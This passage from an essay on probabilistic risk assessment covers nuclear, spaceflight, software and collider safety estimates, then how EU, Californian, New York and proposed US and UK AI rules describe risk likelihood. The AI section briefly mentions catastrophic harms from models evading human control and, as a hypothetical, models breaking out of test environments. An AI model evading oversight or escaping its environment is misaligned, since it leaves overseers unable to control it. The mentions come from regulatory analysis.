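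They also deny that PRAs make predictions at all. They compare a PRA to a model of two fair dice, which gives seven as the most likely total but does not predict that the next roll will be a seven. One accident does not refute a low estimate, just as one double six does not show that dice are loaded. But ten double sixes in a row would be good evidence that they are, and a long enough run of accidents would likewise be evidence against a PRA.

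The figures that go into a PRA have a better record of accuracy than the totals. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts had used for selected components were generally consistent with operating experience. Researchers also compared predictions with experience for five types of whole safety system. The two agreed reasonably well for four types, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. Some early guesses about how often accidents would begin were too high. If the totals are too low, it is more likely because analysts missed some possible accidents or shared causes of failure than because they misjudged how often pumps break, which they can measure.

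### What the Lewis review found

Harold Lewis led a year-long review of WASH-1400 for the NRC by a seven-member group that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U. S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the event-tree and fault-tree method "sound" and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated frequency of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had been too confident in it.

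Some of the study's errors made reactors look safer than they were. Its treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other errors made reactors look more dangerous. For example, Rasmussen's team could not quantify how well operators improvise, as they did during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers could not weigh these errors against each other. They also found some incorrect statistical methods, and calculations that outsiders could hardly follow. According to the NRC's summary, the reviewers criticised the study's staff for ignoring or evading some cogent objections.

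Industry researchers disputed how large the errors in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) were, but both sides accepted that its error ranges might be too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the study with operating experience, cites an industry finding that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

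Other analysts have made the same mistake. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineered systems, in which each team gave an error range around its best estimate. The ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' best estimates. Many teams must therefore have excluded values that equally qualified teams thought most likely.

Overconfidence matters to a regulator even if the central estimate is right. The engineers' range for the hypothetical chlorine tank implied a mean frequency of about once in 19,000 years. If the upper end of that range should have been three times higher and the lower end three times lower, the mean would be about once in 4,500 years, and the tank would fail a limit of once in 10,000 years that it had appeared to meet.

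### The space shuttle

NASA's estimates for the space shuttle are easier to test because the shuttle failed more often. According to collectSPACE, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* cites a NASA official who gives the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. A study for NASA after the accident put the chance at 1 in 78.

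NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

The managers also had better evidence. A safety officer at the launch site had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. That figure included early flights of new designs, and the shuttle's builders took more care than most. But anyone who claimed 1 in 100,000 still had to explain why the shuttle was about 4,000 times safer than other rockets.

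*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used its PRA and three decades of experience to estimate the risk at different stages of the programme. According to collectSPACE, NASA put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*. By these figures, even the engineers would have been too optimistic by a factor of ten, but NASA would also have had only a 7% chance of completing the previous 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the later analysts, who knew about both accidents, overestimated the early risk.

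Other new rockets have also failed much more often on their early flights than PRAs predicted, according to Cross and Vesely in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose builders have already found and fixed many of its faults.

The managers' very optimistic figure for the shuttle did not come from a probabilistic analysis, so it does not show that such analysis fails. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) says NASA's resistance to probabilistic analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." NASA had reason to be wary, because in the 1960s a contractor had calculated that Apollo had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. Six of the seven attempts to land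 succeeded, and all the crews came home.

### Adjusting a model until it passes

It is hard for an outsider to prove that a licensee adjusted its model to pass, since each revision may have a good technical reason. An estimate can become too low even when every revision is correct.

Siu and colleagues explain that analysts often begin with cautious assumptions for every accident and then study only the important ones more realistically. This saves effort, but it means that analysts re-examine high estimates and leave low ones alone. Suppose that a reactor has ten possible accidents, each with a true frequency of 1 in 75,000 a year, so that the true total is 1 in 7,500. The analyst overestimates five of them threefold and underestimates the other five threefold:

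| Stage | Five high estimates | Five low estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 1 in 25,000 each | 1 in 225,000 each | 1 in 4,500 |
| After correcting the high ones | 1 in 75,000 each | 1 in 225,000 each | 1 in 11,250 |

The reactor now appears to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, although its true accident frequency is higher. The analyst has done nothing dishonest and has made five of the ten estimates exactly right. If the first calculation had come out below the limit, perhaps nobody would have looked for errors.

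Studies from the 1990s implied about a 1% chance each year of core damage somewhere in the United States, while more recent ones imply about 0.5%. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to safer plants and partly to changes in the models, but they do not say how much each contributed. Some revisions raised the estimates. The fall is therefore compatible with one-sided refinement, but it is not evidence that licensees adjusted their models to pass.

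Raju takes the industry's efforts to limit its liability for accidents as a sign that it distrusts its own estimates. If a reactor had a $100 billion accident once in 2 million years, the expected cost would be only $50,000 a year, which a company could easily afford. But one accident could still bankrupt the company, so it might want to limit its liability even if it believed the estimate.

### Whether a good ranking is enough

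Defenders of PRA often say it is mainly useful for finding a plant's worst weaknesses, and that its estimate of total risk matters less. Lewis and colleagues similarly wanted the NRC to use the relative importance of different accidents to decide what to research and inspect, but warned against using the absolute figures uncritically. Siu and colleagues add that a PRA estimates the effect of a change to a plant more reliably than the plant's total risk, because many errors are the same before and after the change and cancel out.

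This is a good defence of using PRA to decide what to repair, but a licensing limit applies to the total accident frequency. If a model made every accident look ten times rarer than it is, the ranking would still be correct, and the licensee would repair the right valve first. But a reactor with a true core-melt frequency of once in 5,000 years would have an estimated frequency of once in 50,000 years, so it would pass a limit of once in 10,000 years that it should fail.

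A ranking can also leave out whole classes of accident. Rasmussen's team gave fires only a cursory analysis, and analysts developed detailed fire models only after the fire at Browns Ferry. Most early studies concentrated on accidents at full power, but a French study in 1990 found that accidents while a reactor was shut down or at low power could be about as frequent. Until then, a licensee could have worked through its list of weaknesses without considering what might happen during maintenance.

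The closer a plant is to the limit, the more accurate the total has to be. Siu and colleagues found that the median of recent estimates for 61 American reactors was about 1 in 20,000, half the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Most of the full PRAs from the 1980s that stated their uncertainty had ranges whose top was at least about ten times the bottom, and these ranges generally left out doubts about the model itself. The estimate alone therefore cannot show that a typical American reactor meets the benchmark.

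Estimates of the chance of a core melt in new American designs range from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million, so the designs would meet a target of 1 in 10,000 even if the estimates were too low by a factor of 50. A regulator could reasonably give that margin some weight if it trusted the list of accidents behind the estimates. But the physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis review, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established, and the accident record since then has not proved him wrong.

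### Records that would test the estimates

A regulator could test the industry's estimates as a whole without assuming that all plants are alike. It would record every plant's estimate for every year and compare their sum, which is the expected number of accidents, with the number that occurred. If the estimates for the world's 400 or so reactors averaged 1 in 20,000 a year, 0.6 accidents would be expected in 30 years. If those estimates were ten times too low, the expected number would really be 6. With 30 years of records, the regulator could therefore detect a tenfold error but not a twofold one.

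Near misses would provide evidence sooner than meltdowns because they happen far more often. For example, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) predicts how often a nuclear plant will lose outside power and then have a backup generator fail to start. Researchers could compare that prediction with how often this has happened. A close match would support the parts of the model that deal with common failures, but it would provide little evidence about the risk from a tsunami higher than anyone expected.

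Researchers could also repeat the ammonia exercise with old documents. They would give several teams the drawings and maintenance records of a plant as it was in 1990, hide its later history, and compare their estimates with the leaks and breakdowns that occurred over the next 30 years. This would show whether the teams that disagreed with the majority were careless or had noticed something the others missed.

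To detect one-sided refinement, a regulator could choose some of the accidents a licensee had rated as unimportant and have independent analysts study them as carefully as the important ones. If the estimates for these accidents usually rose, the licensee's total would be too low. The regulator could also require licensees to keep every version of the calculation, so that it could see whether they stopped looking for errors as soon as the total fell below the limit.

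## Failures too rare or too new to measure

Checking an estimate against records requires failures or near misses to count. A new machine has no record, and a very safe one may run for decades without failing. A licensee can still make some claim about how often such a machine will fail, but often a much weaker one than the regulator's target requires.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a machine has run *n* times without failing, and that each run has the same unknown chance *p* of failure, independent of the others. The chance of getting through all *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would be an implausible piece of luck. To find the largest value that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

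(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Being 99% confident would take 4,600 clean runs. The rule also works for hours or years. If the chlorine tank has stood for 30 years without rupturing, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it ruptures less than once in 10 years. A thousand tanks with the same clean record would support a figure of less than once in 10,000 years, if they are all alike.

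Aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the statistical rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or 1 in 10 billion per hour. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 computers on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

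Engineers can extrapolate from the way a program improves as they repair it, but the remaining faults may take too long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about another 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

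Testing is more useful for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target would take little more than a year. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as running it in service.

### What prior evidence can add

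An engineer usually knows something about a machine before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used it in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* to work out how much prior evidence can help.

They first considered an observer with no prior opinion. After any period without failure, this observer should expect an even chance that the system will run for the same length of time again. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. Anyone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less believed before the test that the system would run that long.

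Such a strong belief needs evidence, and software offers less of it than most engineering. A builder can test a beam under excessive load and be confident about normal use, because a beam that holds 20 tonnes will hold 10. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one. The developer's past successes help only a little. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, and the eleventh is just like them, the chance that it will succeed too is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11 in 12. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence combined would be far too weak to show that software meets some requirements.

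In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that this conclusion still held. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone could claim for software, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

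They now put more weight on the chance that a program has no dangerous faults, since careful development is better evidence of this than of any particular failure rate. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others have built on this idea in conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend and assume the worst about the rest.

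Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a reactor's shutdown software has no dangerous fault, and the software then passes 4,600 realistic tests. If there is a fault, the tests would probably have revealed one that strikes often, and one that hardly ever strikes does little harm. The worst case lies in between, at about 1 failure in 4,400 demands. (A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.) Software this bad would pass all the tests about 35% of the time, so passing them reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.76%. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

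0.0376 × 1/4,400 ≈ 1/117,000

An assessor with no prior opinion would put it at about 1 in 4,600, so the prior belief makes a large difference and has to be right. If the assessor is only 50% sure that there is no fault, the worst case is about 1 in 16,500.

Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars as well as to reactors. It makes the assessor's assumptions visible but cannot replace missing evidence. To get from 4,600 tests to a figure of 1 in a billion, the assessor would have to start about 99.999% sure that the software had no fault.

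### How aviation approves software

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) explains where aviation's target came from. Airliners had roughly one accident per million flying hours. Regulators decided that failures of aircraft systems should cause no more than a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that limit among an airliner's hundred or so critical systems gives each a target of one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even if a system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years.

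Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail by combining the measured failure rates of its parts. They must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. For software, the aviation industry gave up on measuring a rate. DO-178B, the standard it adopted in 1992, instead sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, with less demanding requirements for less critical software. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Its developers must trace every requirement through to the code, test the code's structure thoroughly and have independent people check much of the work.

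DO-178B considered the existing methods for setting failure probabilities for software but concluded, in a passage Littlewood quotes, that none was trustworthy enough for certifying aircraft. DO-178C, which replaced it in 2011, kept the same approach.

Aviation therefore has a numerical target, but nobody has to show that the software meets it. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but there is no evidence that it is sufficient. Boeing's representatives drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty, telling Littlewood and his colleagues on the 1998 study that the aim should be a failure rate of zero, supported by a deterministic argument. *Design for Validation* quotes a British aviation official who admitted that his agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software.

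Critical software has flown for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing, which Downer would attribute largely to long experience with similar designs. But developers need confidence in new software before its first flight. The standard is also better at checking code against its requirements than at checking the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but it was acting on false readings from a single sensor.

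### The computer at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two systems that can shut the reactor down automatically. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup uses hard-wired circuits instead of a computer. Nuclear Electric, the licensee, originally wanted to claim that the primary system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

The software became a public controversy before the plant opened. The Independent reported that a group of software specialists had found gaps in the evidence that the program matched its specification. The group's acting chairman, Brian Wichmann, doubted whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric replied that the plant's safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. According to Hansard (1993), officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject, and an MP asked for an independent investigation.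 The minister left the matter to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor.

The inspectorate did not think anyone could demonstrate a numerical reliability for such software in advance, so it used what it called a Special Case Procedure. The licensee had to support its claim with qualitative evidence, including recognised standards, independent checking and a separate assessment of the finished product.

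Analysts examined the code with mathematical tools in the largest exercise of its type, but they could not analyze some of the most complex parts. Engineers tested the software intensively, but the tests did not reflect how often different situations would arise in a real reactor, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed the evidence was too weak to support a figure of 1 in 10,000 but good enough for 1 in 1,000. Nuclear Electric then re-examined the plant's safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient.

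Representative statistical testing came only after the plant had its licence. To be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands on average, engineers need 46,000 tests without a failure. At about five minutes each, these take 160 days, which is expensive but possible.

Although experts had partly guessed the probability, it was useful because it showed how much the plant depended on the software. The licensee could lower its reliability claim for the software because the backup did not share the software's faults. Multiplying the software's failure probability by the backup's, which was 1 in 10,000, gives 1 in 10 million for both failing together. Littlewood and Strigini say the whole protection system needed that figure, but the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

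Littlewood suggests a more defensible way to use a simple backup. Suppose the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has any design fault. The assessor can pessimistically assume that a faulty backup always fails when the primary does. If the primary's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is faulty, the chance of losing both is still 1 in a million. Engineers could never test for 1 in a million directly, but they might be able to justify the two figures used to calculate it.

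Later designers aimed for higher reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that the proposed British version of the EPR, a French-designed reactor, needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 44,000 years at five minutes a test. HSE recorded that the designers reduced their reliability claims for some of the computer systems during its assessment. ONR then required them to justify the revised figures, individually and in combination, and to show that a newly added backup was different enough from the computers.

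### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Some calculations give probabilities far smaller than any test could confirm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is right. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100. The total is

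0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

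One objection is that a mistake could equally well have made the risk look too high. This is true of ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, the true risk can hardly be lower. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

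A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, which is the number people know least about. With the other figures unchanged:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

A wrong argument can have a true conclusion, so an assessor should not assume that every mistake exposes people to a large risk. The formula is most useful for showing where more work would help. For example, adding a second, independent argument with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong would reduce the total in the first row from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. The gain would be smaller if the two arguments shared assumptions, as the legs of two-legged arguments often do.

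### Colliders and the atmosphere

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

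Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments, although the conclusion held up despite the flaw.

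Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave no probability for this but offered three arguments against it, each needed only if the earlier ones failed. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped and survived similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

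*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure holds only if the analysis is right. Ord and colleagues asked how likely disaster could be if the analysis were flawed, for the risk to still be acceptable. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the analysis had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. A physicist might well think it was far lower, but Ord and colleagues wanted someone to make that argument.

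The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar question. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the energy losses exceeded the gains, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperature they considered. They thought further work was desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

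This was a deterministic argument with a safety margin, like those for reactor fuel. A magazine later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been willing to accept a risk of up to about 3 in a million, a figure that Tegmark has since invoked for AI. Bethe denied there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was impossible. He was right about the atmosphere, but the scientists still had to judge the chance that they had made a mistake. Castle Bravo's yield was at least 1.9 times the prediction. The two calculations concerned different reactions, but an error of that size could have used up a margin of 1.6.

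### Deliberate acts

Past frequencies are a poor guide to sabotage because attackers respond to the defences. Suppose somebody attacks the chlorine tank once every 1,000 years. An attack through the gate would succeed 50% of the time, and one through the control software 10% of the time. Attackers choose the gate, so an attack succeeds once every 2,000 years. The company then hires guards, who reduce the success rate at the gate to 5%. An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep using the gate calculates one success every 20,000 years. But attackers who know about the guards will switch to the software and succeed once every 10,000 years.

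The guards might also discourage people from attacking at all, in which case the analyst would have underestimated their benefit. A fault tree with fixed frequencies does not capture either response. Attackers can also cause simultaneous failures that would hardly ever coincide by chance, for example by disabling two independent pumps on the same night.

Regulators therefore often assume an attack will happen and ask whether the defences would hold. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a "design-basis threat", a hypothetical attack by adversaries with specified abilities and weapons, and the NRC stages mock attacks to test the guards. Officials still have to judge which attackers are plausible, but they don't need to estimate how many attacks to expect each year.

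The probability that an attack will succeed once attempted is easier to estimate. If guards defeat 30 mock attacks in a row, the 3/n rule gives at most a 10% chance that the next one will succeed. This limit applies only to attackers like those in the exercise, and a real attacker may spend a year looking for a method that nobody rehearsed.

### Whether a subjective estimate is still useful

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners whom they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, believing that demanding such figures wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply, like Apostolakis, that the uncertainty exists anyway. People who disagree about which development practices are safest are disagreeing about how often the approved systems will fail, so they need probabilities to settle the matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)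 similarly argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but not all. Where they can, a company that gives up on numbers too early and merely follows a standard may miss improvements that the ALARP duty would require.

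Subjective estimates, like the teams' estimates for the ammonia plant, can settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same answer. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster range from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 100,000. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000, every estimate is below it and the experts need not agree. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, the decision depends on which expert the regulator believes, and a single figure of 1 in 500 million would be falsely precise. In that case, the regulator would do better to ask the licensee for an independent argument or a smaller hazard, and to refuse permission if it gets neither.

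## What AI laws and developers' safety documents ask for

The developers of the most capable AI models face several of these difficulties at once. Their models are new and change every few months, some of the harms people fear would be deliberate, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Lawmakers have mostly responded by specifying the size of the harm in numbers but describing its likelihood in words. Developers also describe the overall risk from their models in words, even when they have measured a great deal about how those models behave.

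### The European code

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code voluntary, so a developer may comply with the Act in another way.

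A developer that signs the Code must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. This is stricter than Seveso III, which lets a chemical company describe the conditions for an accident instead of its probability. But the developer can choose the format. It could pair a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". It could also give a single score such as "moderate", which doesn't show whether the harm is likely but small or unlikely but severe.

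AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this kind of estimation a major advance over what companies were doing. It is an advance, because a developer that signs the code must at least consider likelihood, but the developer can comply without giving any figures.

The estimate also need not determine whether a risk is acceptable. The developer judges that using tiers it defines by what a model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then explains to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, why the risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, for instance in case its tests understated the model's abilities, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. It may release the model only if the risk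 is acceptable under the criteria it wrote itself.

Under the Code, a developer can describe the chance of a catastrophe in words, but must be more precise about timing. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,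 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the Californian law quantifies the damage but describes the probability only as "material". Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100 people. A British nuclear plant with the same chance of killing 100 people would exceed ONR's basic safety level of 1 in 100,000. Under the Californian law, the developer has to decide whether the risk is "material", and two honest developers could reach different answers.

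A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither document has to include a probability, and the law does not let the state refuse a release.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This may discourage outright lies, but a vague statement is hard to prove false. An investigator could check the logs if a developer wrote that its models break out of their test environments once in 100,000 sessions, but would first have to establish what "low" meant if the developer wrote only that the risk was "low".

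New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two laws now share one definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier version of New York's bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. On an ordinary reading, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a massacre could be material without making the massacre probable. The change from "probable" to "material" may therefore have widened the law considerably, though the exact extent is unknown.

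The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask developers for numerical estimates without a new law.

### Proposals in Washington and London

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators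 would examine the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the department would then have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

"Imminent" describes when a harm might happen, not how likely it is. A model with a 30% chance of enabling a deadly attack within five years might not pose an imminent risk, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so tomorrow might. Anthropic had used other terms in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which it based the draft, uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as proposing that governments be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

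Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to the harm threshold because the government could not act on a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The word "imminent" might restrict the government even more. Officials would have to persuade a judge, and they could lose for lack of evidence about the size of the risk, as the agency did in the benzene case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

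British MPs have asked for limits that developers do not set themselves. In October 2026 the House of Commons business committee questioned executives from four AI companies. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, OpenAI's representative said the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. Anthropic's representative said of its released models, "we think they are safe". OpenAI's answer shows that a developer may withhold a model without calculating a probability. But an outsider cannot tell from either answer how much risk the company would accept.

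The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), followed in November. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the report identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Two of them are that the country has not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds, and that developers do not have to produce an independently scrutinised safety assessment before releasing a high-risk system. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the result. Ministers could still set a threshold in words rather than numbers, but every developer would have to meet the same one.

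The government has not adopted this plan. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that the prime minister later proposed: human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. A limit on risk is not among them.

| Document | Harm | Likelihood | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Words or numbers | "Probability", in words or numbers | Voluntary |
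| SB 53 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | Proposal |

### Capability thresholds and inability arguments

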